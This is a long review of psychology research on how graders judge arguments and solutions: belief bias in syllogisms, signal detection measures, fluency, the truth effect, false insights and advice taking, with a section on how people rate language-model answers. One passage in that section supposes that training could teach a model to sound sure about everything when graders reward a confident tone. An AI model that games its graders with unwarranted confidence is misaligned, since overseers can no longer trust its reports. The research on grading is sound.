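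Many participants explained their verdicts or thought aloud. When an argument was valid but its conclusion unbelievable, 68% of those who accepted it mentioned both premises, compared with 19% of those who rejected it. Among those who accepted it, 26% mentioned something irrelevant to the logic, compared with 63% of those who rejected it. Evans and colleagues think some of these people were justifying a verdict they had based on the conclusion alone. A grader's written reasons could mislead in the same way.

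### Why validity mattered more for unbelievable conclusions

In the first experiment, people accepted believable conclusions equally often whether or not they were valid, but accepted unbelievable ones 38 percentage points more often when they were valid. The contrast was weaker in the other two experiments. Validity raised acceptance by 20 points for believable conclusions and 49 for unbelievable ones in the second experiment, and by 24 and 47 points in the third.

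One explanation, called selective scrutiny, is that people accept a believable conclusion without checking and look at the logic only when they disagree. This fits the first experiment well but not the other two, where people accepted valid arguments for believable conclusions more often than invalid ones, so some of them must have been checking. The recordings of people thinking aloud also give it little support. After mentioning the conclusion, people went on to the premises in 31% of cases when the conclusion was unbelievable and 27% when it was believable, too small a difference to explain the verdicts.

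Stupple and Ball (2008), in *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, found more belief bias on complex problems. This also counts against selective scrutiny, because if people accepted believable conclusions without looking at the premises, the complexity of the premises shouldn't affect the bias.

Another explanation, misinterpreted necessity, is that people reason first and use their beliefs when the reasoning is inconclusive. The premises in the table's third row neither prove nor contradict the conclusion. Someone who doesn't realize that a valid conclusion must follow from the premises may accept it because it is true and nothing in the premises contradicts it. Quayle and Ball (2000), in *Working memory, metacognitive uncertainty, and belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, also treat belief as a rule of thumb for people who are uncertain, and link that uncertainty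 to how much working memory a problem demands.

*Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* (Lambell, Evans and Handley, 1999) describes a third account, based on mental models. People imagine one situation that fits the premises and then look for others in which the conclusion fails, but they are less willing to look when the conclusion is believable. For the third row, they might imagine cheap, harmless cigarettes and expensive, addictive drugs. The conclusion holds in that situation, and a person who already believes it has little reason to imagine one in which only cigarettes are addictive. As with the water jars, people stop searching once their first result satisfies them.

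Misinterpreted necessity and mental models explain why people accept invalid arguments for believable conclusions. These two theories have more trouble explaining why people reject valid arguments for unbelievable conclusions. In a valid argument the conclusion follows from the premises, so a longer search would find no counterexample. Yet people accepted valid arguments 24 to 46 points less often when the conclusion was unbelievable than when it was believable. Presumably many people didn't reason far enough to see that the conclusion followed.

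Evans and colleagues also suggested that their materials might be responsible. Other students had rated the believable conclusions near the top of a seven-point scale but the unbelievable ones only about a point below the middle, so belief may have increased acceptance more than rejection. Later experiments that included neutral conclusions count against this. Lambell and colleagues report that only the unbelievable conclusions were accepted at a significantly different rate from the neutral ones. Belief bias may therefore cause more false rejections of unbelievable conclusions than false acceptances of believable ones.

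### When people produce their own conclusion

If belief bias comes from looking at a supplied conclusion, it should disappear when people produce their own. Morley, Evans and Handley (2004), in *Belief bias and figural bias in syllogistic reasoning*, tested this with two experiments on judging conclusions and two on producing them. They found belief bias only in the judging experiments. The order of the information in the premises influenced people who produced conclusions but not those who judged them.

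The order of terms in the premises affects which conclusion people produce, an effect psychologists call figural bias. For example, if some bakers are singers and all singers are runners, it follows both that some bakers are runners and that some runners are bakers. People tend to produce the first conclusion because it keeps the order in which the premises introduce bakers and runners.

Morley and colleagues use the two biases to infer whether people start from the premises or the conclusion. People who work forward from the premises can be influenced by their order, while people who work backward from the conclusion can be influenced by its believability. If they are right, supplying an answer can introduce a bias that is absent when people find their own. A grader might accept a bad argument because its conclusion is believable, even though they would never have produced that argument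 themselves.

The order of terms may have some effect on judges, though. Stupple and Ball (2007), in *Figural Effects in a Syllogistic Evaluation Paradigm*, describe biases related to the order of terms in supplied conclusions as robust. Evans and colleagues found no significant effect when they reversed the terms in their second experiment, but they had chosen forms of syllogism in which order matters least.

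The stronger challenge comes from Markovits and Nantel (1989), in *The belief-bias effect in the production and evaluation of logical conclusions*, who found belief effects in both tasks. They divided 186 French-speaking university students into four groups. Two groups judged conclusions to eight syllogisms, and two wrote their own conclusions or answered "none" if nothing followed. In each pair, one group had problems in which logic and belief conflicted, such as:

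All flowers have petals.

Roses have petals.

It doesn't follow that roses are flowers, because the first premise allows things other than flowers to have petals. The other group got the same problems, but with an invented word such as "pennes" in place of "roses", so that they had no belief about the conclusion. The table gives the average number of answers, out of eight, that departed from logic in the direction belief would favour.

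| Task | Invented words | Logic and belief in conflict | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging a conclusion | 2.36 | 3.05 | 30% |
| Producing a conclusion | 2.39 | 3.89 | 63% |

Students made many of these errors even with invented words, so belief can't have caused most of them, but it added errors in both tasks. Markovits and Nantel had expected less bias when people produced a conclusion, because producing one forces them to use the premises. Belief instead seemed to affect production more, although the difference between the tasks was not statistically significant.

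### What could explain the disagreement

The choice of comparison is probably not the reason. Markovits and Nantel compared belief-laden problems with neutral ones, but they report that Oakhill and Johnson-Laird compared believable conclusions with unbelievable ones in 1985 and found that belief affected the conclusions people produced.

A better explanation may be how easily the believable conclusion comes to mind. Most people already know that roses are flowers and could write it down as soon as they saw the two words, but they don't have "some addictive things are not cigarettes" ready in the same way. In the production task, 74% of the answers to problems like the one about roses gave the invalid but believable conclusion, compared with 40% for problems with invented words. A well-known fact that comes to mind easily may work much like a supplied answer.

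Markovits and Nantel suggest that people produce a conclusion in two stages. They first draw it from the premises and then evaluate it, and belief influences the evaluation when they are uncertain. The errors on valid problems fit this account. For example, the premises that all animals love water and that cats do not like it imply that cats are not animals. On problems of this type, hardly anyone wrote the believable opposite, but 46% gave no definite conclusion, compared with 32% when the problems used invented words. Some of these people may have thought of the valid conclusion and then rejected it, as most of the chess specialists did with the pawn push.

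On this view, belief bias arises when people judge conclusions, and it affects production when they judge their own ideas. The option of answering "none" may have encouraged them to do this, because they had to decide whether their idea was good enough. Both results could then be right, since people who write down their first idea without judging it would show the effect of order but not of belief. An experimenter could test this by giving people the same premises with and without the option of answering "none".

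Lambell and colleagues tried a different way to reduce the influence of a supplied conclusion. They had 80 students judge eight syllogisms on a computer and varied whether the conclusion appeared above or below the premises. For some students, the second part appeared three seconds after the first. The students accepted 72% of believable conclusions and 44% of unbelievable ones. Putting the conclusion first made their logic worse in one condition, but putting the premises first did not reduce belief bias. However, three seconds is hardly long enough for people to work out their own conclusion before they see the supplied one.

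### Worse reasoning or a lower threshold

Researchers usually measured reasoning by subtracting the share of invalid arguments that people accepted from the share of valid ones. By this measure, people reason better about conclusions they don't believe. In 2010, Dube, Rotello and Heit argued that this result was mistaken and that belief changes only how readily people accept an argument (the criterion, c), not how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones (the sensitivity, d').

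*The neural correlates of belief bias* (Rotello and Heit, 2014) gives the rates from one of these experiments. H and F are again the acceptance rates, here for valid and invalid arguments.

| Conclusion | H | F | H − F | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | .86 | .61 | .25 | 0.80 | −0.68 |
| Unbelievable | .68 | .32 | .36 | 0.94 | 0 |

People reasoned clearly worse about believable conclusions as measured by H − F, but as measured by d' they reasoned almost as well and were much more lenient.

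The choice between these measures depends on how F and H change when judges become more lenient without getting better or worse at reasoning. Each level of leniency gives a pair of values for F and H. Plotting these pairs, with F on the horizontal axis and H on the vertical, gives a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Suppose that a judge recognizes whether an argument is valid with probability D, and otherwise guesses "valid" with probability g. Then

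H = D + (1 − D)g

F = (1 − D)g

H − F = D

In this model, a more lenient judge guesses "valid" more often, which raises H and F by the same amount, so the ROC is a straight line and H − F is the right measure of reasoning. If people who accepted 32% of invalid arguments and 68% of valid ones became lenient enough to accept 61% of invalid ones, they would also accept 97% of valid ones. In the experiment, people accepted only 86% of valid arguments with believable conclusions, so under this model they must have reasoned worse about them.

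Signal detection theory assumes instead that impressions of validity vary in strength, which produces a curved ROC. A judge with a d' of 0.87 would accept 66% of valid arguments when accepting 32% of invalid ones, and 87% when accepting 61%. These figures are close to both rows of the table, so one level of reasoning ability with two thresholds for accepting an argument could explain the result. If the ROC is straight, the data indicate worse reasoning, but if it is curved, they indicate little or no change.

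Researchers can trace the shape by asking people to rate their confidence, for example on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". Counting only the top rating as acceptance gives H and F for a very strict judge, counting the top two gives them for a slightly more lenient judge, and so on. Dube and colleagues found that the resulting lines were curved.

Rotello and Heit also describe an experiment that produced a similar pattern without using beliefs. Changing people's expectations was enough to create an apparent conflict between belief and logic. One group was told that 85% of the conclusions to a set of abstract syllogisms were valid, and another was told that 15% were, though half were valid for both groups. If the first group's problems are treated as believable and the second's as unbelievable, people were right 74% of the time when this invented "belief" agreed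 with logic and 44% when it did not.

Critics replied that a curve based on confidence ratings may not apply to people who only answer "valid" or "invalid", as in most of the research. People who are certain may still spread their ratings over the scale, which could make a straight line look curved. The critics reanalyzed older data and data from Dube and colleagues, concluded that the line for "valid" or "invalid" answers is straight, and maintained that belief does more than change the threshold.

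Assuming a curve doesn't remove the difference from the 1983 experiments either. The acceptance rates that Evans and colleagues reported give these values:

| Experiment | d', believable | d', unbelievable | c, believable | c, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.30 | −1.41 | +0.75 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1.43 | −0.75 | +0.41 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 1.63 | −0.89 | +0.74 |

The threshold shifted a lot in each experiment, but people were also better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they didn't believe the conclusion. These estimates are rough because they combine people who judged only one or two arguments of each type, and combining judges with different thresholds can distort d'. For example, if one judge accepts 31% of valid and 7% of invalid arguments and another accepts 84% and 50%, each has a d' of about 1, but the d' calculated from their average acceptance rates is only about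 0.76.

A later analysis of 22 experiments and 993 participants allowed for such differences between people and between problems. It found no overall difference in sensitivity between believable and unbelievable conclusions, which supports the view that belief mainly moves the threshold. The curves were also symmetrical, so researchers can calculate d' from simple verdicts without confidence ratings.

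People differed, however, in a way the average doesn't show. In one of the experiments, 182 participants had also taken a three-question test in which each question, like the bat-and-ball problem, has a tempting wrong answer. Those who got at least one question right had a d' of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones, compared with 0.49 and 0.55 for those who got none right. The better reasoners were more accurate on both kinds of argument, but they were noticeably worse at spotting flaws when the conclusion was believable.

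Trippas, Handley and Verde, in *The SDT model of belief bias*, similarly found that belief affected accuracy on complex syllogisms but not on simple ones. Rotello and Heit add that this effect appeared in people with higher cognitive ability who had unlimited time. Expert graders are more like these people than like hurried beginners, so they might be lenient towards arguments for conclusions they believe and also less likely to notice the flaws in them.

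As with unfamiliar solutions, a change in c doesn't show whether people require less of an argument when they like its conclusion or whether the argument seems stronger to them. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, used a more elaborate signal detection model and concluded that people require less.

Belief also seems to affect how people judge everyday arguments. In *Belief in the Claim of an Argument Increases Perceived Argument Soundness*, Wolfe and Kurby (2016) had people judge one-sentence arguments about spanking and television violence. In their first experiment, people's beliefs did not predict how well they told sound arguments from unsound ones.

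*Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (2014) reports two experiments in which people saw two syllogisms at once and had to choose the valid one, a task that requires no threshold for calling an argument valid. They showed no evidence of belief bias. This supports having graders compare solutions side by side, at least when the quality of the reasoning is what matters.

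### People who had studied logic

Training in logic may not protect people from belief bias. In *How to Get Rid of the Belief Bias*, Macchi, Poli and colleagues (2019) tested 80 humanities students in Milan who had taken a logic course of at least 64 hours, and 50 who had not. The trained students answered the questions at the end of their logic exam. Nearly everyone in both groups accepted the valid syllogism. The invalid one was that all flowers fade and all roses fade, so all roses are flowers, which has the same fault as the problem about petals. Only 10% of the trained students and 4% of the untrained ones rejected it, a difference that could be due to chance.

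The original question was "Does the conclusion follow from the premises?" Macchi and colleagues then gave new groups the invalid syllogism with different wording.

| Question | Untrained students who were right | Trained students who were right |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the conclusion follows | 4% | 10% |
| Whether it follows by the criteria of logic | 41% | 67% |
| Whether it necessarily follows | 66% | 77% |

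Macchi and colleagues conclude that people had misunderstood what the experimenter wanted and could reason well enough once they knew. Naming the criteria of logic helped the trained students more than the untrained ones, which fits this interpretation. The trained students had the relevant knowledge but hadn't realized that the question called for it, even though they had just taken an exam on the subject.

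But the second experiment didn't include a valid syllogism. The word "necessarily" may have made people more reluctant to accept any argument, which would raise the share of right answers on an invalid one even if their reasoning hadn't improved. Macchi and colleagues raise the same objection to an earlier experiment by Newstead and others, in which long instructions about logical necessity led people to reject 83% of invalid arguments for believable conclusions. They also accepted only 75% of the valid ones, compared with 92% in the first experiment by Evans and colleagues.

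Those figures nevertheless give a d' of about 1.6, which indicates more than a general reluctance to accept arguments. In a later replication attempt, people rejected 56% of the invalid arguments and accepted 81% of the valid ones, for a d' of about 1.0. Better instructions probably help people tell valid arguments from invalid ones, but how much they help is uncertain.

Skill at abstract logic did not remove the bias for Markovits and Nantel's students either. Those who had answered a set of abstract problems perfectly made fewer belief-type errors than the other students, but they still averaged 1.50 out of eight with invented words and 2.33 when logic and belief conflicted.

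University students who have taken one logic course and are given a syllogism about roses differ from professional logicians working in their field. The results still suggest that expertise may not help if the instructions don't make clear how to use it. A grader asked "Is this a good solution?" may reasonably assume that a correct final answer is enough. Asking whether each step follows from the previous ones would make the task clearer.

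### A believable answer reached by a strange route

Belief bias depends on whether the judge believes a conclusion, unlike a mental set, which depends on how used the judge is to a method. A judge can already accept an answer but be unfamiliar with the method used to reach it.

Suppose 100 people enter a knockout tennis tournament, and the question is how many matches they will play. The obvious method is to count the matches in each round, with one player sitting out whenever the number of players is odd:

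50 + 25 + 12 + 6 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 99

A less familiar method is to notice that every match eliminates one player. All but the champion must be eliminated, so there are 99 matches.

A judge who has counted the rounds already believes the answer is 99, so belief bias predicts that this judge will readily accept the argument from elimination. It also predicts leniency towards a bad argument for the same answer, such as that every player needs an opponent except the champion, so one should subtract 1 from 100. It does not predict that the judge will prefer counting the rounds, because both methods give the same answer.

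A mental set could make the judge prefer counting, either by making the judge hold the argument from elimination to a higher standard or by keeping the judge's attention on the size of each round. A higher standard would offset the leniency that comes from believing the answer, so the two biases could cancel out.

The syllogism experiments give people premises and a conclusion but no route between them, so they can't show how strongly an unfamiliar route affects a judge. People have to work out for themselves whether the premises lead to the conclusion. It is like telling someone that jars of 23, 49 and 3 units can measure 20 units, without saying how. Judging a syllogism is therefore partly a matter of finding the connection, and someone who doesn't find it has little to go on except the conclusion. Belief may have less influence when a solution spells out its steps, as the argument from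 elimination does.

A judge who had miscounted the rounds and arrived at 98 would have two reasons to resist the argument from elimination: its unfamiliar method and its unexpected answer. If the judge rejected it, we could not tell from the verdict alone which reason was responsible.

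## Solutions that seem right because they are easy to take in

The round-by-round count of matches in the tennis tournament is easy to follow, because most people have added up columns of numbers since childhood. The argument from elimination is shorter, but many readers have to stop and think about what losing players have to do with the number of matches. A judge may notice only that the first solution was easier to follow, and trust it more.

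Psychologists call this kind of ease processing fluency, usually defined as a "metacognitive experience of ease during information processing" (Calio, Nadarevic and Musch, 2025, *Assessing the truth effect's reliability and test–retest stability*). People can mistake this feeling about their own thinking for information about the subject.

A mental set could affect how people judge solutions, as well as how they find them, through fluency. Practice makes a method easy to follow, and the reader could take that ease as a sign that the solution is correct, even if they also check the steps. Readers would then accept solutions that use familiar methods more readily, whether or not they are correct (a lower criterion, c), but would be equally good at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones with familiar and unfamiliar methods (the same sensitivity, d').

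Practice clearly makes a method easier to follow. Psychologists have often tested whether ease makes things seem true, but mostly with kinds of ease unrelated to methods. The effect is much less certain to hold when a competent person checks a worked solution.

### Print, timing and symmetry

The simplest experiments change how a statement looks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Aha! The 23-Across Phenomenon* describes one in which volunteers judged the truth of statements such as "Osorno is in Chile". Some statements appeared in dark type on white and others in gray on gray, which was harder to read. Volunteers judged the easily read statements more truthful.

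*Moment of (Perceived) Truth*, by Webb, Laukkonen and colleagues, describes a 2010 study in which Sascha Topolinski and Rolf Reber showed participants an anagram or a mathematical problem, followed by its solution after a shorter or longer delay. Solutions that appeared sooner seemed truer. *The Eureka Heuristic* (Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen, 2018) reports that in one such comparison, people were more likely to judge an anagram's solution correct when it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150. A difference of a tenth of a second is too short to work anything out, so the people who saw the solution sooner had no better reason to believe it.

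In *Gaining Insight Into the “Aha” Experience*, Topolinski and Reber use fluency to explain why insights feel right. When a solution appears suddenly, a problem that was hard a moment ago becomes easy, and this surprising ease brings both pleasure and a feeling of truth.

*The use of heuristics in intuitive mathematical judgment* (Reber, Brun and Mitterndorfer, 2008) reports two experiments on a different source of ease, symmetry. People saw addition problems with dots in place of numbers, so 12 + 24 = 36 would appear as groups of 12, 24 and 36 dots. The dots formed symmetrical or asymmetrical patterns, and some of the sums were wrong. People had to decide quickly whether each sum was correct, and they accepted more of the symmetrical ones, both correct and wrong.

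People also accepted more of the wrong sums when the dots were symmetric, so symmetry did not simply make the dots easier to count. Better counting would have led people to accept more of the correct sums and fewer of the wrong ones. On the fluency account, a familiar method should likewise lead people to accept more solutions, both correct and wrong.

But this task is very different from marking a proof. People in a hurry can't count 36 dots, so they had to rely mostly on a general impression. Symmetry may also have influenced them without any feeling of ease, if they thought orderly patterns were more likely to be right. Reber and colleagues mention anecdotes about people who take beauty as a sign of truth in mathematics, and someone can hold that view as a considered opinion.

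First impressions might also affect whether a judge checks a solution properly. *Initial judgment of solvability* (2023) examines how people decide at a glance whether a problem can be solved. Earlier research had found that people thought anagrams more solvable when the scrambled letters were easy to pronounce. The 2023 experiments used puzzles made of shapes or words, half of them impossible. People's quick judgments depended partly on how easily they could name the shapes or how common the words were, and partly on what share of the puzzles the experimenters had said were solvable.

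In an earlier experiment with the shape puzzles, people later spent more time on the ones they had initially thought solvable, whether or not those puzzles could be solved. The 2023 study again found that first impressions predicted the later attempt for shapes, but not for words. These people were judging problems, not solutions, but a grader who glances at a strange proof and thinks it won't work could likewise give up before reaching the step that makes it work.

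### Repetition and knowledge

Repetition makes something easy to take in by making it familiar, so it is a closer match to a familiar method than print or symmetry is. In a typical experiment, people sort trivia statements by topic, do something else for a few minutes, and then rate the truth of those statements and some new ones. They tend to rate the statements they have already seen as truer, which psychologists call the truth effect.

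The tendency to rate repeated statements as truer is well established. *Pre-registered Grant Report by Emma Henderson and Team* describes a study, with a plan fixed in advance, in which 85% of participants showed this effect. The effect shrank with each longer interval between the first reading and the rating. Calio and colleagues cite a reanalysis of eight datasets in which most people showed the effect but some rated repeated statements as less true.

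Susceptible people are hard to identify. Calio and colleagues measured the effect in the same 166 people twice, about a week apart, and the size of a person's effect in one session was a poor predictor of its size in the other. They think the measure itself is too unreliable. An employer could not rely on a test of this kind to screen out graders swayed by familiarity.

Most of these experiments use statements whose truth people don't know, such as "The actor Keanu Reeves was born in Lebanon". An expert grader knows more, but knowledge doesn't always protect against the effect of repetition. Calio and colleagues describe a 2017 study by Brashier and others in which repetition made claims more credible to younger adults whether or not they had the relevant knowledge, though knowledge tended to protect older adults.

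Knowledge may protect people only when something prompts them to use it. Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) describe two studies by Calvillo and Harris in which people saw headlines they already knew to be true or false. Repetition raised the ratings of headlines that had first appeared as statements, but not those that had first appeared as questions. Calvillo and Harris think a question makes people focus on accuracy. Similarly, the students in Milan who had studied logic did better when the question mentioned logic.

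Recalling a fact is also different from checking an argument. Someone who half remembers where an actor was born can't settle the matter by thinking harder, but a mathematician can go through a proof line by line. Checking should therefore protect a grader better than remembering does, as long as the grader goes through the steps rather than just waiting for something to feel wrong.

The effect of a single repetition may wear off in weeks, but an expert keeps using a familiar method. It is also harder to notice that familiarity makes a solution easy to read. Readers can see that gray type makes a text hard to read and allow for it, but when a familiar method reads easily, the ease seems to come from the quality of the solution.

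Calio and colleagues describe a rival explanation for the truth effect, in which people judge a statement by how many things in memory it connects to and how well those things fit together. Repetition strengthens the connections, which makes the statement easier to read and more credible. If this explanation is right, a solution that uses a familiar method would gain credibility from its links to what the expert knows, and rewriting an unfamiliar solution in simpler words might not fully make up for the lack of such links.

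### Insights that belong to something else

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2020), in *The dark side of Eureka*, tested whether a moment of insight could make an unrelated claim seem true. They gave 300 people claims with one word scrambled. Webb and colleagues give the example "Kangaroos keep growing until they die", with "kangaroos" scrambled as "kgraaoosn". People rated claims as truer when they had solved the anagram, even if the claims were false. The effect was largest, about 0.63 standard deviations, when they reported an "aha" moment.

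People who solve the anagram learn which animal the claim is about, but not whether the claim is true. Laukkonen and colleagues think people mistook the sudden certainty of solving the anagram for certainty about the claim about kangaroos. A grader could make the same mistake with a solution that has one satisfying step, and feel more confident about the other steps.

Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues (2022), in *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true*, repeated the experiment with opinions that nobody can prove, such as "Free will is a powerful illusion". They tested two samples of 1,500 Americans, the second as a direct replication, and ran a further experiment with 1,564 people. The table shows average truth ratings on a scale from 1 to 12.

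| What came before the rating | First sample | Replication | Further experiment, anagram in the claim | Further experiment, anagram solved ten seconds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anagram | 5.75 | 6.22 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Unsolved anagram | 6.45 | 6.69 | 6.67 | 6.11 |
| Solved anagram, no insight | 6.29 | 6.45 | 6.73 | 5.93 |
| Solved anagram, with insight | 7.28 | 7.29 | 7.45 | 6.17 |

Insight raised the ratings of solved claims by 0.7 to 1 point when the anagram was part of the claim. This main result was well supported, but others were less certain. In the further experiment, the difference between solved and unsolved anagrams was not statistically significant. Among solved anagrams, the effect of insight was not significantly smaller with the delay than without it.

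The delay didn't isolate the effect of time, either. People in the delay group solved the anagram from a hint alone and saw the claim only afterwards, so the anagram was no longer part of the claim. Either the delay or this separation could have weakened the effect.

Claims with an unsolved anagram were still rated higher than claims with no anagram. In the first two samples, exclusions may partly explain this difference. The researchers excluded people who solved no anagrams or never had an insight, which removed about a third of the anagram group in the first sample and nobody from the group without anagrams. The difference remained in the further experiment, which had a fairer comparison. Perhaps spending several seconds trying to complete a claim makes it more convincing even without an insight.

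Laukkonen and colleagues argue that ordinary fluency can't explain their results. Solving an anagram should make a claim easier to process with or without an insight, yet only solving with insight seemed to raise ratings. Claims with no scrambled word are the easiest to read, but people rated them lowest. This second argument works against a theory about overall ease, but less well against Topolinski and Reber's theory, which concerns a sudden gain in ease, because a claim that is clear from the start produces no such gain. *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* reports a link between insight and a fall in how hard a problem seems, which fits Topolinski and Reber's theory.

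This suggests that readers don't always judge unfamiliar methods more harshly. A reader who puzzles over the tournament and then sees that every match eliminates one player may feel a sudden certainty that adding up the rounds never gives. An unusual solution could therefore seem less credible than a routine one while the reader is struggling with it, but more credible once the reader sees the idea. A grader would then be too hard on unusual solutions that stay obscure and too easy on those with a neat but faulty idea.

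Familiarity can also produce a false insight. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, people saw words related in meaning to a target word, and then an anagram that looked like the target but had a different solution. For example, someone who has read about hospitals might see "nurst" and think of "nurse", although the letters spell "turns". Many people had an "aha" moment for the wrong word. This happened only when the anagram looked like the target and followed words related to it. The chess novice who saw a checkmate that wasn't there may have made the same kind of mistake.

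### When ease is a good sign

Trusting the feeling of insight is often sensible. Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen describe an experiment in which people squeezed a grip sensor as soon as they felt an insight. Solutions that came with an insight were more often correct, and the harder the squeeze, the more likely the solution was to be correct. The anagram results from 2022 are similar. In the first sample, people appear to have solved roughly 64% of the anagrams that gave them an insight and 22% of those that didn't.

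An "aha" feeling is a far from perfect sign that a solution is correct. *What about False Insights?* reports average "aha" ratings of 66.5 for correct solutions and 52.3 for wrong ones, but 37% of the wrong solutions scored above the average for correct ones. The participants had found these solutions themselves. A feeling that helps someone choose among their own ideas may be less useful for judging another person's, particularly if that person has worded the idea to be persuasive.

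Laukkonen and colleagues suggest that an insight feels right to the extent that it fits what a person already knows. If so, experts should be able to trust the feeling more than novices, since their knowledge is broader and more accurate. But an unusual solution may fit poorly with the methods an expert has learned, so the feeling could be weak even if the solution is correct.

Difficulty might also help by making a reader slow down and check. A grader who skims a familiar calculation could miss an error they would notice in an unfamiliar one, and so judge the unfamiliar solution better. But the research on solvability suggests that people sometimes spend less time on what looks hopeless at first. Paying graders to finish every solution, or asking for a verdict on each step, would make them less likely to give up early.

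### The style of AI answers

This matters in practice to developers of AI systems because language models can produce confident, well-organized prose for both right and wrong answers. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate how likely a model's answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple-choice, from school to professional level, and others were trivia. The participants, most of whom weren't experts, saw the model's explanation but not its confidence in the answer.

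The researchers also computed each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They then measured how often a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model and questions | Answers that were right | Right answer rated higher, by people | Right answer rated higher, by the model's own confidence |
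|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 59% | 75% |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 60% | 75% |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 63% | 59% | 78% |

If the impressions follow normal curves with equal spread, these figures correspond to a d' of 0.3 to 0.4 for people and about 1 for the models. The models therefore contained useful information about their own reliability that their explanations didn't convey.

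In a second experiment, 179 people saw answers in nine styles. Each answer began with "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am not sure" or similar words, and came with a long explanation, a short one or none. The typical long explanation had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and an answer without an explanation had about nine. People were more confident in an answer when its wording expressed more certainty, and also when its explanation was longer.

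The longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People gave the right answer a higher rating 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, and the statistical analysis favored no real difference. Like symmetry in the dot sums, length only made people more willing to accept an answer.

People may have taken length as a sign that the model knew the subject, or assumed that an answer with reasons was well founded. Such beliefs about what good answers look like can mislead a grader even when the text is tedious. The result is not a straightforward fluency effect, because a hundred words take more effort to read than nine.

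One of the explanations shows how good style can hide bad reasoning. A moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the question is what the two carts then have in common. The answer is velocity, because they are moving together. In the short, confident version, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer but wrote that "velocity is a vector quantity that is conserved in collisions". In fact, momentum is conserved, and the first cart slows down. Because the answer is correct and the explanation sounds technical, a grader would need to know some physics to notice the error.

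The low scores in the table are a poor guide to how well specialists judge current models, because the models tested are several generations old and the participants knew less about the questions than a specialist would. A long explanation might make a specialist more accurate, since a physicist, for example, can use the extra detail to find a mistake.

A grader who relies on tone can judge well when the model's wording reflects its confidence. When Steyvers and colleagues matched the wording to the model's own confidence, people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be right, and they told right answers from wrong ones better. Training could spoil this match if graders give higher marks to answers that sound sure and the model learns to sound sure about everything.

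### Smooth wording for a strange method

How easy a solution is to read depends on both its method and its wording. The argument from elimination could read like this:

Every match sends one player home. Ninety-nine players go home, so there are 99 matches.

Or it could read like this:

The matches correspond one-to-one with the elements of the set of non-champions, which has cardinality 99.

Both use the same unfamiliar method, but the first is far easier for most people to follow. A pupil who invents a method may also explain it clumsily, so a teacher's low mark could be a reaction to the method or to the explanation. A language model, however, can describe a strange method in very smooth prose. The method would make the grader more doubtful while the prose would make them more trusting, and the verdict wouldn't show how strong either influence was.

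Steyvers and colleagues varied the wording and length of explanations, but not whether the method was one the participants would have used. The experiments on timing and symmetry supplied answers without a method. The preference for algebra among future teachers in Flanders could have causes other than ease of reading. We can't predict from any of these results which influence would be stronger.

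To find out, an experimenter could write four versions of each solution, pairing a familiar or unfamiliar method with smooth or awkward prose, and make a flawed copy of each version. A flawed copy of the smooth argument above might read: "Every match sends one player home. There are 100 players, so there are 100 matches." Different graders would see different versions, and the experimenter would calculate d' and c for each combination.

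Familiarity would be hard to separate from ease of reading, since a familiar method is probably easier to follow even when the wording is equally simple. The experimenter would need to record reading times or ask graders how easy each solution was to follow, then compare familiar and unfamiliar solutions that they had found equally easy. If graders still demanded more of the unfamiliar ones, ease of reading could not fully explain the difference. If the difference disappeared, rewriting unusual solutions more clearly might be enough to have them judged fairly, although it would also make flawed ones more convincing.

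## Answering before or after seeing someone else's answer

A grader can count the tennis matches before reading the argument from elimination, or read the argument first. Counting first gives the grader an independent answer to compare with the supplied one, but also one they may want to defend. Reading first avoids that problem, but the supplied solution may dominate the grader's thinking, as a colleague's diagnosis can for a second doctor. Psychologists who study advice have compared the two orders, though mostly with numerical answers rather than worked solutions.

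### How far people move towards advice

In the usual experiment, people estimate a quantity, see another person's estimate, and then give a final one. The weight they put on the advice is the share of the distance that they move towards it:

weight on advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

If someone first answers 100, receives advice of 140 and then settles on 110, they give the advice a weight of (110 − 100)/(140 − 100) = 0.25. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway towards it, and 1 means they adopted it.

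Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000) found in *Advice Taking in Decision Making* that people give advice less weight than their own opinion. People also quickly judged how reliable an adviser was, and an adviser could lose a good reputation more easily than gain one. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022) cite this work among several studies in which the average weight on advice is commonly between 0.2 and 0.3.

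Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, found similar results when he asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events and paid them for accuracy. The advice came from other students who were about as accurate, so the participants had no general reason to prefer their own estimates. They still gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged below 0.5.

In his sample question, a student dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905 and then sees an estimate of 1830. The midpoint is about 1868, one year before the canal opened. A student who gave the other estimate a weight of 0.27 would move only to 1885.

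Advice still helped, cutting the average error from 56 years to 45. Yaniv calculated afterwards that the best weight for the advice would have averaged 0.44, which is 0.17 more than people gave it, but adding 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%. The right weight also depends on who gives the advice. *Context of advice* points out that even equal weighting gives an expert's advice too little weight.

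People moved about a quarter of the way on average (a weight of 0.27), but the weight varied widely. It was 0.3 or less in 58% of cases and 0.7 or more in 22%, so people sometimes largely replaced their own answer. This matters for grading, where a judge usually has to accept or reject a solution outright.

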